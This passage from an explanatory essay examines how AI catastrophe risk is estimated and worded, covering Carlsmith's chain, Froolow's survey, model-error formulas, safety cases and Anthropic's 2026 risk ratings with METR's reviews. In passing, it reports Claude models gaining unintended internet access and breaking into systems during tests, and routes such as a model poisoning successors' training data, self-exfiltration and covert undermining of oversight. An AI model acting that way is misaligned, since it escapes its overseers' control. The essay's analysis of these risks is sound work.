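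Long chains like this one tend to produce probabilities that are too low. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they rate the later ones as less likely than they should. They are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so each extra step lowers the product. And a catastrophe could happen without all six steps, which is why Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound. But a short chain can hide how many things have to go wrong. Carlsmith's three-step version gave 4.6%, but this was a weak check because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

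Anyone who thinks "5%" leaves out too much can add to it in at least four ways. The range in these examples is Carlsmith's, and the other numbers are invented.

| Way of stating ignorance | Example | What the analyst must supply |
|---|---|---|
| A distribution over the probability | "5% on average, with a 90% chance that the right figure is between 0.5% and 18%" | How likely each value is |
| A range with no distribution | "Between 1% and 40%" | The two ends |
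| Belief and plausibility | "Evidence for a catastrophe has a weight of 0.01 and evidence against it 0.19; the other 0.8 is ignorance" | A weight for the evidence on each side |
| An allowance for model error | "5% if these steps are the right ones and 10% if not, with a one-in-five chance that they aren't" | The chance that the argument fails, and the risk if it does |

### Froolow's distributions

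In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the health economist Froolow replaced Carlsmith's single values with distributions. Froolow surveyed 42 people with an interest in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. Froolow asked what would happen once human-level AI had been invented, which left out Carlsmith's first step, and added a step to exclude deliberate misuse. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and did this 5,000 times.

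Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Froolow summarised the 5,000 products as 1.6%. About half were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. Froolow concluded that we probably live in a world where this risk is low.

As an example, suppose a chain has two steps, each step's probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the two are independent.

| Probabilities of the two steps | Product | Chance of this combination |
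|---|---|---|
| Both 90% | 81% | 25% |
| One 90%, the other 10% | 9% | 50% |
| Both 10% | 1% | 25% |

The median product is 9%, but the mean is 25%. One low value makes the product low however high the others are, so most combinations fall well below the mean. The ratio of the mean to the median grows with the length of the chain. With four such steps, the mean is 6.3% and the median is 0.8%.

Froolow is right about this effect, but it doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. If someone drew one of these combinations at random and then ran the two steps, both would happen 25% of the time. The 9% describes a typical combination. In the survey, about 5% of the products were 50% or more, so they alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the probability, which is more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 products was about 9.7%.

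The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from how and when Froolow averaged the answers. Both figures use the geometric mean of odds, but Froolow got 18.7% by pooling the answers to each question and then multiplying, and 1.6% by multiplying first and then pooling. With arithmetic means, the result is about 9.7% in either order, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. The geometric mean of odds can be a reasonable way to pool experts' opinions, but these 5,000 products are random mixtures of different people's answers, and most of them were nobody's opinion. When Froolow asked the same 42 people directly for the overall probability, their average was 23.2%.

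A few very low answers also had a large effect on the estimate. When Froolow dropped extreme answers, including the lowest tenth, it rose from 1.6% to around 7%.

Another weakness is that the method draws each step's probability independently, and Froolow concedes that it is "incredibly brittle" to correlation. Someone who thinks AI will be hard to make safe may also think it will be hard to contain. If the two steps in the example were always both high or both low, the mean would rise from 25% to 41%.

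Calling the products "worlds" is also misleading. One respondent might think our survival depends on something like a fair coin toss. Another might think making AI safe is equally likely to be almost trivial or almost hopeless. Both would answer 50%, and the simulation would treat their answers identically, though only the second respondent expects to learn from research which kind of world we are in.

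Froolow's main recommendation was to look at the whole distribution instead of relying on a single number, because a low-risk world and a high-risk world call for different policies. That is good advice, but the 1.6% is a poor estimate of how likely the catastrophe is.

### A range and nothing more

An analyst can give a range for a probability even without being able to say how likely each value in the range is. In an example from *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), an evaluator puts a model's chance of producing inaccurate information between 25% and 50%, instead of at 40%. Statisticians call the two ends of the range the lower and upper probabilities, and the pair an imprecise probability.

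For the die with three hidden faces, the chance of a star came out at 1/3 or 5/12, depending on what we assumed about those faces. The range from 1/6 to 4/6 is appealing because it needs no such assumption. *Possibilistic inferential models* (2025) defends this sort of imprecision as an honest attempt to capture everything that is uncertain, rather than a sign of a poor assessment.

But a range doesn't show whether 2% is more credible than 39%. It also widens quickly when the probabilities of several steps are multiplied. And someone who can't choose between 3% and 8% will probably find it just as hard to say whether the top of the range is 30% or 40%.

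For high-stakes decisions about AI, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends aiming for the higher levels of a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell. At Level 1, an analyst only identifies the worst case. At Level 5, the analyst publishes a family of exceedance curves and states how much confidence each deserves. Level 5 would be ideal, but it requires knowledge that people who give only a range don't have.

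### Belief and plausibility

Lohn proposes reporting how much evidence there is for and against an event. Belief is the weight of the evidence for it, and plausibility is 1 minus the weight of the evidence against it. Suppose one face of a six-sided die definitely has a star, two are definitely blank, and the other three are unknown. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6, and the plausibility is 4/6. The gap between them, 3/6, is ignorance.

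For catastrophes, Lohn writes this as a triplet [C, N, I]: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't, and ignorance. The three numbers add up to 1, and Lohn converts them into a probability with the rule

p = C / (C + N)

For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6), or 1/3. Very different triplets can give the same probability:

| Triplet | Belief (C) | Plausibility (C + I) | Probability |
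|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 | 0.997 | 25% |

The upper triplet is like a four-sided die with one star and three blanks, where you can see every face. The lower one is like a 1,000-sided die of which you have seen only four faces, one with a star and three blank. If the fifth face you saw had a star, your estimate would rise from 25% to 40%. A policymaker would want to know which die an expert has in mind, but "25%" alone doesn't show this.

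Triplets can also help show where people disagree. In another of Lohn's examples, sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and worried experts hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.1% and 25%, but both groups see equally strong evidence for it. They disagree only about the evidence against it, so they might make more progress by discussing that.

The rule for p implicitly assumes that the unseen faces have the same mix as the seen ones. If we instead split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, p for the 1,000-sided die is 49.9%. The triplet is useful for showing how much ignorance there is, but it doesn't determine what probability to assign to that ignorance.

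Bigger problems arise when experts conflict. Suppose two experts say they are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. The analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance or evidence against a catastrophe. If they are evidence against it, the experts' statements partly contradict each other, with a total conflict of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 0.29. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

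| Treatment of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two statements can therefore produce a belief of 3% or 32%. Dempster's rule can also give absurd results. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to no harm and 1% to a moderate accident, and another assigns 99% to a catastrophe and 1% to a moderate accident. The rule assigns 100% to the moderate accident because it is the only outcome both experts consider possible.

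Both rules also assume that the experts have independent evidence. If the experts have read the same articles, either rule counts those articles twice. For two experts who are each 70% ignorant, Lohn calculates that Dempster's rule reduces the ignorance to 50%, while logarithmic pooling, a method for shared evidence, leaves it at 70%.

Lohn acknowledges that the choice of combination rule can lead to "strange and varied outcomes", and that experts' weights may be no more accurate than their probabilities. The practical proposal is to keep asking experts for the probability and also ask how strong the evidence is on each side. Those questions are worth asking even if nobody applies a combination rule to the answers.

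### The chance that the argument is wrong

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people dispute the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios as well as the numbers in them. A distribution over Carlsmith's six probabilities shows uncertainty about the numbers, but not about the six steps themselves. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) offers a way to account for the chance that a whole argument is unsound.

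Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. If the catastrophe happens, it happens either with a sound argument or with an unsound one:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

The probability of two things together is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical line for "given", this becomes:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

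A risk assessment normally supplies only P(X | A). Suppose it claims a risk of one in a million, there is a 1% chance that the argument is faulty, and the risk in that case is 1%. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

The risk is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the claimed figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a faulty argument. With the same two 1% assumptions, other claims change as follows:

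| Claimed risk | Risk after allowing for a faulty argument |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| One in a million | About one in 10,000 |
| One in a billion | About one in 10,000 |

Model error hardly affects large risk estimates but dominates very small ones, so lowering the claimed risk from one in a million to one in a billion makes almost no difference to the overall risk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a disaster probability below one in 10^40, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which applies the same reasoning to the courts, reports that a physicist spoke of probabilities that low.

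In general, a mistake could just as well make an estimate too high as too low. But an estimate of one in a million can be too high by at most one in a million, while it can be too low by far more.

Ord and colleagues' main cases are particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the Earth. One analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk from a particular danger at the Brookhaven collider below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a mistake, the whole argument had about a 0.3% chance of containing one. It did contain a mistake, because it relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, and nobody would be around to observe a planet that hadn't. Two researchers pointed this out only after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, below one in a trillion, so the mistake hadn't hidden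 a danger, but nobody knew that while the collider was running during those five years.

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by considering separately whether its theory is adequate, whether its model of the particular case is adequate, and whether its calculations are correct. In 1954 American weapons designers understood the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, and a bomb they expected to yield at most 8 megatons yielded 15. Even simple calculations go wrong. Studies of hospitals imply that 1% to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. AI risk assessments rest on much weaker theory than nuclear physics, so a 1% chance that such an assessment is seriously flawed seems optimistic.

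The hardest number to choose is the risk if the argument fails. If it were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total in the example would be about one in 500,000. A faulty argument for safety doesn't make a thing dangerous. Dropping a pencil is harmless even if someone's proof of that is wrong. A sensible approach is to use the risk one would have estimated without seeing the argument, perhaps starting from the expert surveys. That estimate should also cover the "radical uncertainty" that *Dark Speculation* (2025) discusses, in which nobody can list all the relevant events.

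A second, independent argument reduces the risk a lot. If each argument has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance that both are faulty is one in 10,000, and the total risk in the example falls to about two in a million. But two arguments for an AI model's safety often share an assumption, such as that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. If the second argument is also faulty in half the cases where the first is, the total risk is still about one in 20,000.

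### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually ends with an unqualified claim, for example that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how much confidence such a claim deserves.

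One small part of a safety case about cyberattacks is the claim that a developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. For this to be true, monitoring must catch the attack within one day, the developer must update its safety case within five more, and it must then shut the system down within another day. Including the assumptions that link the evidence to these claims, the argument has seven parts, all of which must hold.

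If the seven parts are independent, confidence in the whole is the product of the confidences in each part. A more cautious method adds up the doubt in each part and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives a minimum whether or not the parts are independent. With 95% confidence in each part, the product is 70% and the minimum is 65%. To reach 95% for the whole, each part needs about 99.3% under either method. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach that level for claims about future events, and the seven parts were only a fragment of a full case.

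Under these methods, a developer that spells out more of its assumptions gets a lower score, even though its argument may be better. The independence assumption is also doubtful, because the same team and budget may support monitoring, updating and shutdown. And a case with several separate arguments for one claim could do better than a chain in which every step must hold. The exact scores therefore deserve little trust, but it is still hard to get high confidence from many uncertain parts.

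Suppose a safety case claims a risk of one in a million, the developer is 95% confident in the argument, and the risk would be 1% if the argument failed. The formula for model error then gives a total risk of about one in 2,000. To keep the contribution from a faulty argument down to one in a million, the developer would need to be 99.99% confident in the whole argument. For a seven-part argument like this one, that means being about 99.999% confident in each part.

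A developer can choose to make a weaker claim. Barrett and colleagues contrast a claim of no cyber risk with a claim that the probability of harm above a given amount is at most a stated figure. The second claim is easier to support, and a regulator can compare it directly with a risk threshold.

Published safety cases have not reached this point. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model could not scheme, meaning that it could not pursue hidden aims while avoiding detection. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the company did not analyze how much confidence its claims needed. The reviewers didn't work out a figure either, because the case still had unresolved objections, including some that Google DeepMind had raised itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adds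 that the test results only weakly confirmed the case's stronger claims, which were that the model was not as stealthy as the best humans and that it lacked a basic awareness of its situation in real use.

### Does anything beyond the average matter?

Under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, people should pick the option with the best average outcome, weighting each outcome by its probability. On this view, a 1% risk estimate calls for the same choice whether it is based on thorough study or guesswork, if people must choose now and can't learn more.

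In practice, developers can usually learn more. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and holding a model back would cost $2 billion. Researchers have studied model S thoroughly and are sure that its risk of causing the catastrophe is 1%. They know little about model G, which has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of posing a 10% risk, so its average risk is also 1%. Releasing either model has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is less than the cost of holding it back.

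Suppose a test could reveal which kind of model G is. The developer would hold G back only if the test found danger, which would happen 10% of the time, so the expected cost would fall to $0.2 billion. The test is therefore worth up to $0.8 billion. The same test would be worth nothing for model S, because there is nothing left to find out. Expected utility theory itself therefore requires the distribution whenever the developer can gather evidence. This is the best reason to follow Froolow's advice, provided the spread reflects facts someone could discover and not just differences in temperament between respondents.

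The distribution also matters when a risk recurs. If the 1% is a yearly risk, model S has an 18% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in 20 years. Model G has only a 9% chance, because it is probably harmless.

Defenders of imprecise probabilities object that nobody can justify the 90% and the 10% for model G. Perhaps all anyone can say is that its risk is between 0% and 10%. Holding the model back is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%, so the range doesn't show whether to do it. A common rule is to assume the highest risk in the range, here 10%, which means holding the model back.

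Philosophers who insist on precise probabilities object that judging bets by the worst probability in a range can make you turn down a certain gain. Suppose you put the chance of some event between 20% and 70%. One bet pays you $15 if the event happens and costs you $10 if it doesn't. A second bet pays you $15 if the event doesn't happen and costs you $10 if it does. Judged by the worst probability in your range, each bet loses money on average, so you refuse both, but taking both would have earned you $5 for certain. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can avoid this mistake by judging them together, so the argument isn't decisive. Still, a worst-case rule can go wrong when people apply it to one decision at a time, which is how companies usually decide on releases.

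Worst-case reasoning also has a problem known as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability of an enormous disaster is enough to forbid something, anybody can block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that this problem isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities people have proposed are far from tiny. That is a good answer for Carlsmith's 5%, but a weaker one when the claimed risk is one in a million and the rest of the probability comes from a guess about model error.

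The same paper argues that when doing nothing is itself one of the options, people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model must therefore choose an average, even if the evidence supports only a range. The developer can still publish the range and the break-even point. For model G, readers would then know that evidence putting the risk clearly above or below 2% would settle the decision, and they could judge whether the developer had looked for it.

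## Putting likelihood into words in risk reports

Developers usually state likelihood with a word such as "low" and leave readers to work out what it means. They rarely publish a range of probabilities or a break-even point.

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when an American estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped run the CIA office behind the estimate, tells the story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). When a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant, Kent said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, so they disagreed even about whether an attack was likely.

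### Scales that attach numbers to words

Kent wanted analysts to give each word a fixed range, such as 75%, give or take about 12 points, for "probable". American intelligence agencies now follow ICD 203, a directive with seven bands of likelihood. British agencies use a "probability yardstick", and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, has its own scale.

| Term | Kent | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | Climate panel |
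|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Likely" or "probable" | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| "Unlikely" (Kent: "probably not") | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
| "Very unlikely" or "highly unlikely" | none | 5–20% | 10–20% | 0–10% |
| Lowest term above "impossible" | 2–12% | 1–5% | 0–5% | 0–1% |

An event with a 15% chance is "very unlikely" to an American intelligence analyst but only "unlikely" to a climate scientist. Anyone who uses these words in an AI risk report therefore has to state which scale they are using.

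The climate panel also has a separate scale for confidence, from "very low" to "very high", based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence too, and tells analysts not to state both in the same sentence because readers confuse them.

These scales would not be much use for AI catastrophes because they have almost no words for probabilities below 1%. The experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. On the climate panel's scale, both 0.3% and one in a million are "exceptionally unlikely", although the first is 3,000 times the second. A scale for catastrophes needs several bands below 1%, like the nine bands that Wisakanto and colleagues base on orders of magnitude.

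### How readers interpret the words

Publishing a scale doesn't mean that readers will use it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked volunteers to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what probability each one conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50% than the panel intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". The answers also varied with the readers' politics and their views on climate change.

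Budescu and colleagues then tried printing the numerical range next to the word in each sentence. This brought readers' answers closer to the panel's meaning and reduced the differences between readers. A larger study in 2014, with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, found the same pattern across 17 languages. Some participants could consult the panel's conversion table, and others saw the range in the sentence. The second group did better, though many of its answers still fell outside the range.

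The remedy takes little effort, and AI developers have little reason not to use it. Interpreting a probability as closer to 50% than intended also does more damage when the intended probability is tiny. A reader who takes a 90% chance to be 70% underestimates it by less than a quarter, but one who takes a 0.1% chance to be 5% overestimates it by a factor of 50. The experiments didn't test probabilities that small, and they mostly involved ordinary readers rather than regulators, so the size of the error in AI risk reports is unknown.

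### Anthropic's ratings in February 2026

Anthropic summed up its February report with one rating for each of four dangers:

| Danger | Overall rating |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Automated research | "Very low" |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

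Anthropic gives no probabilities with these ratings, and it's unclear how they rank. It added "but not negligible" to its rating of the risk from sabotage but not to its rating of the risk from automated research. It may consider the risk from automated research smaller, or it may have just worded the two ratings differently.

The report's example of a 50% rise in the likelihood of a global catastrophe describes how large an effect would worry Anthropic, not how likely that effect is. The company also described two extreme cases for sabotage. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything they did, Anthropic would consider a catastrophic contribution "very unlikely". If models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, it would consider one "highly plausible". These cases show what the rating depends on, but Anthropic didn't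 give a probability of catastrophe for either.

An explanation from the year before isn't much clearer. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" to mean that its models "do not pose a significant risk" of actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophes. That doesn't tell readers how low the risk is, because they don't know how large a risk must be to count as "significant".

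The vagueness matters because Anthropic used these ratings to judge that its risks were low and that, with this in mind, its continued development of AI passed "a societal cost-benefit test". Someone might reasonably call either a one-in-a-million or a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe "very low". But if the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, the expected toll is about 8,000 deaths for the first and about 800,000 for the second. People outside the company can't check the cost-benefit test without knowing which chance is closer to what Anthropic had in mind.

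Anthropic has also kept the same words while its estimate changed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as "very low". In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The added clause was helpful because the rating alone would have hidden the increase, but readers still can't tell whether the risk rose by a tenth or tenfold.

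### The August argument on misalignment

In August, Anthropic replaced its sabotage section with a longer argument about "misalignment in high-stakes settings". The argument covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It considers eight routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data or copying itself out of the company's control.

Anthropic defines the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour that nobody prevents. For each kind of misalignment, this is a product of three factors:

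risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm not mitigated

The argument distinguishes misalignment that Anthropic already knows about from unknown, severe misalignment. It then divides the unknown kind into "pervasive" misalignment, which would appear across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment, which might appear only in conditions too narrow for testing to find. Anthropic rates the factors in words:

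| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm | Will the harm be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | "Low" | "Likely" |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | "Very unlikely" | No separate rating | "Somewhat likely" |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | "Low" | "Likely" |

The main claims give no number for any of these words, and "somewhat likely" isn't on any of the four scales above. Mowshowitz, who went through the argument claim by claim, calls the three-factor formula an accounting identity. The formula is true by definition, but it doesn't show how to measure the factors.

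Applying the American intelligence ranges to pervasive misalignment shows how much the words leave open. "Very unlikely" means 5% to 20%. If we treat "somewhat likely to be mitigated" as "likely", 55% to 80% of the harm is mitigated and 20% to 45% is not. Anthropic gives no rating for the harm, so we invented the range in the middle row for the chance of a global catastrophe if nobody intervenes.

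| Factor | Low end | High end | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pervasive misalignment occurs | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| It would lead to catastrophe if nobody intervened | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Fraction not mitigated | 20% | 45% | 2.25 |
| Product | 0.01% | 0.9% | 90 |

The same words could therefore describe a risk of one in 10,000 or nearly one in 100. Anthropic may well use "very unlikely" for probabilities below 5%. On the climate panel's scale, the term includes probabilities down to zero, so the product has no lower limit above zero.

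A reader who misjudges one of a company's probability words will tend to misjudge the others in the same direction, because a company that uses "unlikely" for very small probabilities probably does so throughout its report. If the reader's errors about the three factors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the middle 90% of products would span a factor of about 17 instead of 90. (This treats each range as a 90% interval and assumes lognormal distributions.)

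The table also shows that "likely to be mitigated" can lower the risk only modestly. Mitigating 55% of the harm cuts the risk by a factor of about 2, and mitigating 80% cuts it by a factor of 5. To cut it a hundredfold, Anthropic would have to mitigate 99%. Since known misalignment has already occurred, its low rating therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that the expected harm is low.

### Where the factors depend on one another

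Anthropic offers four lines of evidence that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and the results of its alignment tests. It considers it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, experiments with deliberately harmful training and what the company knows about how it trained these particular models.

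Four moderate reasons can add up to a strong one. Say that we start from even odds, that "unlikely" means 20% and that "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, we can multiply the odds:

1/4 × 1/4 × 7/13 × 7/13 ≈ 1/55

That is a probability of about 1.8%, which most people would call "very unlikely". But if all four lines reflected the same underlying evidence, the probability would stay at about 20%. The correct figure must be somewhere between the two, depending on how much the lines of evidence have in common.

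They share at least one important assumption. The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably can't deliberately undermine the company's oversight without getting caught. Good behaviour in tests is reassuring only if this is true, and Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if it were false. But "unlikely" can mean a chance of up to 33% that the models have these capabilities on the climate panel's scale, and up to 45% on the American one.

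Mowshowitz finds another dependence, between the first factor and the last. Pervasive misalignment would be a serious danger only if the company had failed to detect it, and a company that hasn't detected a problem is unlikely to have mitigated its effects. This is a strong objection, because the fraction left unmitigated has to be estimated for a world in which testing has already failed. If that fraction were 90% instead of 45%, the top of the table's range would double to 1.8%.

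Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that the eight routes are sufficient. Anthropic thought about and prepared for each one, so its success in dealing with them is poor evidence about routes it hasn't imagined.

The ratings also seem inconsistent. Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". Mowshowitz points out that the overall risk must then be at least "low", because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Yet Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Unless the overall rating leaves out engineered misalignment, either Anthropic uses "low" for two different amounts of risk or the overall rating should have been "low" anyway.

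Despite these faults, the August argument is more useful than a rating alone. Anthropic set out its claims separately, so Mowshowitz could identify the ones he disagreed with. The company could fix much of the remaining problem by printing a probability range beside each likelihood term.

### Raising a rating because of uncertainty

Anthropic nevertheless raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Mowshowitz notes that the models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation, and that Anthropic discovered this only in a later review. Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft, and The Next Web quotes the model's finding that the change "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

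It can be reasonable to raise a risk rating while believing that the arguments for the old one probably still hold, because "probably" isn't enough to support a claim that a risk is very small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk is 0.01% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 1% if it isn't. By the formula for model error, raising the chance of an unsound argument from 1% to 10% increases the overall risk from 0.02% to 0.11%. Anthropic would still be 90% sure of its argument, but the risk would be more than five times as high. Mowshowitz, who disputes several of the claims, would have chosen "low" for this reason even if he had accepted all of them.

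Anthropic also raised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It had discovered that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to the models without these filters. Anthropic searched the transcripts, found no clearly concerning misuse and thought it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice. However, it says the discovery makes other unknown problems more likely.

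Anthropic deserves credit for this correction, but the correction also shows that the word it used in February expressed more confidence than its knowledge of its own safeguards justified. With a separate confidence rating, readers might have known that the estimate depended on safeguards the company hadn't fully checked.

When a report uses one scale for both likelihood and confidence, a reader can't tell what a change in the rating means. If Anthropic's next report returns to "very low", the reason might be that researchers have explained the incidents, that the company has improved its safeguards, or that its newer models behave better. The reader also can't tell what to ask for. A well-understood risk that is too high requires stronger safeguards or less use of the model, while a poorly understood one may first require better tests.

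Severity goes into the same word as well, because Anthropic's formula gives expected harm.

February's rating for novel weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", breaks the American rule against putting likelihood and confidence together, but it was more informative than August's "low" for misalignment because it covered both. It was still ambiguous. Anthropic may have thought the risk was very low and raised the rating to allow for uncertainty, or it may have thought the risk was low but might turn out to be much higher.

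### METR's review of the August case

METR's reviewers in effect judged the risk and the argument separately. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication.

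Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

Because of that last doubt, a reader may learn very little from a report that the risk is low. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that a company's methods will lead it to report "low" 95% of the time if the risk is low and 70% of the time if it is high. After the company reports "low", the chance that the risk is high falls only from 10% to 7.6%. A reader who already thought the risk was probably low would be right to go on thinking so, but with only slightly more confidence than before.

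How long the low rating will last also depends on the reason for it. If a model is safe because it shares its developer's aims, a more capable successor trained in the same way may be safe too, but a rating based on the model's inability to do much harm yet becomes less reassuring as its abilities improve. Anthropic and METR agreed on the word "low", but METR's reasons are much less reassuring about the next model.

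METR had reached similar mixed verdicts before. In March, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4.6 but found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR accepted "very low" for automated research despite the problems with Anthropic's staff survey. A headline saying that METR "agrees" with Anthropic is accurate in each case but omits what METR concluded about the evidence.

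### How others word it

OpenAI's best-known labels, High and Critical, describe what a model can do, while Anthropic's ratings describe the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI could therefore call a model High in biology while Anthropic called the biological risk from an equally capable model "very low", and both could be right. A reader who compared the two terms would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's model was more dangerous.

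OpenAI's precautionary wording for ChatGPT agent has an advantage over Anthropic's August rating because it separates the state of the evidence from the decision. But its phrase "no definitive evidence" is about as vague as "low".

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, assesses the research on AI risks in general instead of rating one company's models. It describes experts as divided about the likelihood of humans losing control over AI and gives no probability of its own. That is a fair account of expert opinion, and it shows the disagreement, which Anthropic's single word for a contested decision does not. But a policymaker would also want to know how far apart the experts are, because people who disagree might hold estimates of 1% and 2%, or of 0.12% and 20%, like the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project.

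### One rating written out in full

Anthropic could have kept the word "low" in August and still told readers what it meant. Here is one way to write the misalignment rating, in which every number and date except the evidence date is invented:

> We rate this risk as low, meaning a 0.1% chance (1 in 1,000) that misaligned actions by Mythos 5 or Model 2 before the end of 2027 will cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people by 2035 and would not otherwise have happened. This estimate uses evidence up to 15 July 2026 and assumes that our present safeguards stay in place and that nobody steals the models. We have low confidence in this estimate. We think there is a 90% chance that these models cannot hide dangerous behaviour from us, in which case the risk is about 0.01%. If they can hide it, the risk is about 1%. Before the incidents in our cybersecurity tests, we put the chance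 that they could hide it at only 1%, which gave an overall risk of about 0.02%. Our estimate has risen only because we now put that chance at 10%.

This takes two paragraphs instead of one word, and critics would dispute the numbers, but they could say which ones they disagreed with. For example, someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the models could hide dangerous behaviour could work out that the overall risk should be about 0.3%. In the original estimate, more than nine tenths of the risk comes from that possibility, so better tests for this ability would do the most to change the estimate.

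## When numbers and tiers claim more than the evidence supports

Replacing "low" with "0.1%" makes a rating clearer, but it can also make a developer look better informed than it is. False precision means giving more detail than the evidence supports, which is different from being wrong. If someone glances at a large jar of sweets and guesses that it holds 1,347, and it holds 1,350, the guess is very accurate, but the last digits were luck. Someone who guesses "about a thousand" when the jar holds 3,000 is wrong but hasn't claimed much detail.

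Tiers can be falsely precise, just as numbers can. Anyone who puts a model in the second tier instead of the third implies that they can tell which side of the boundary it is on.

### xAI's numerical limits

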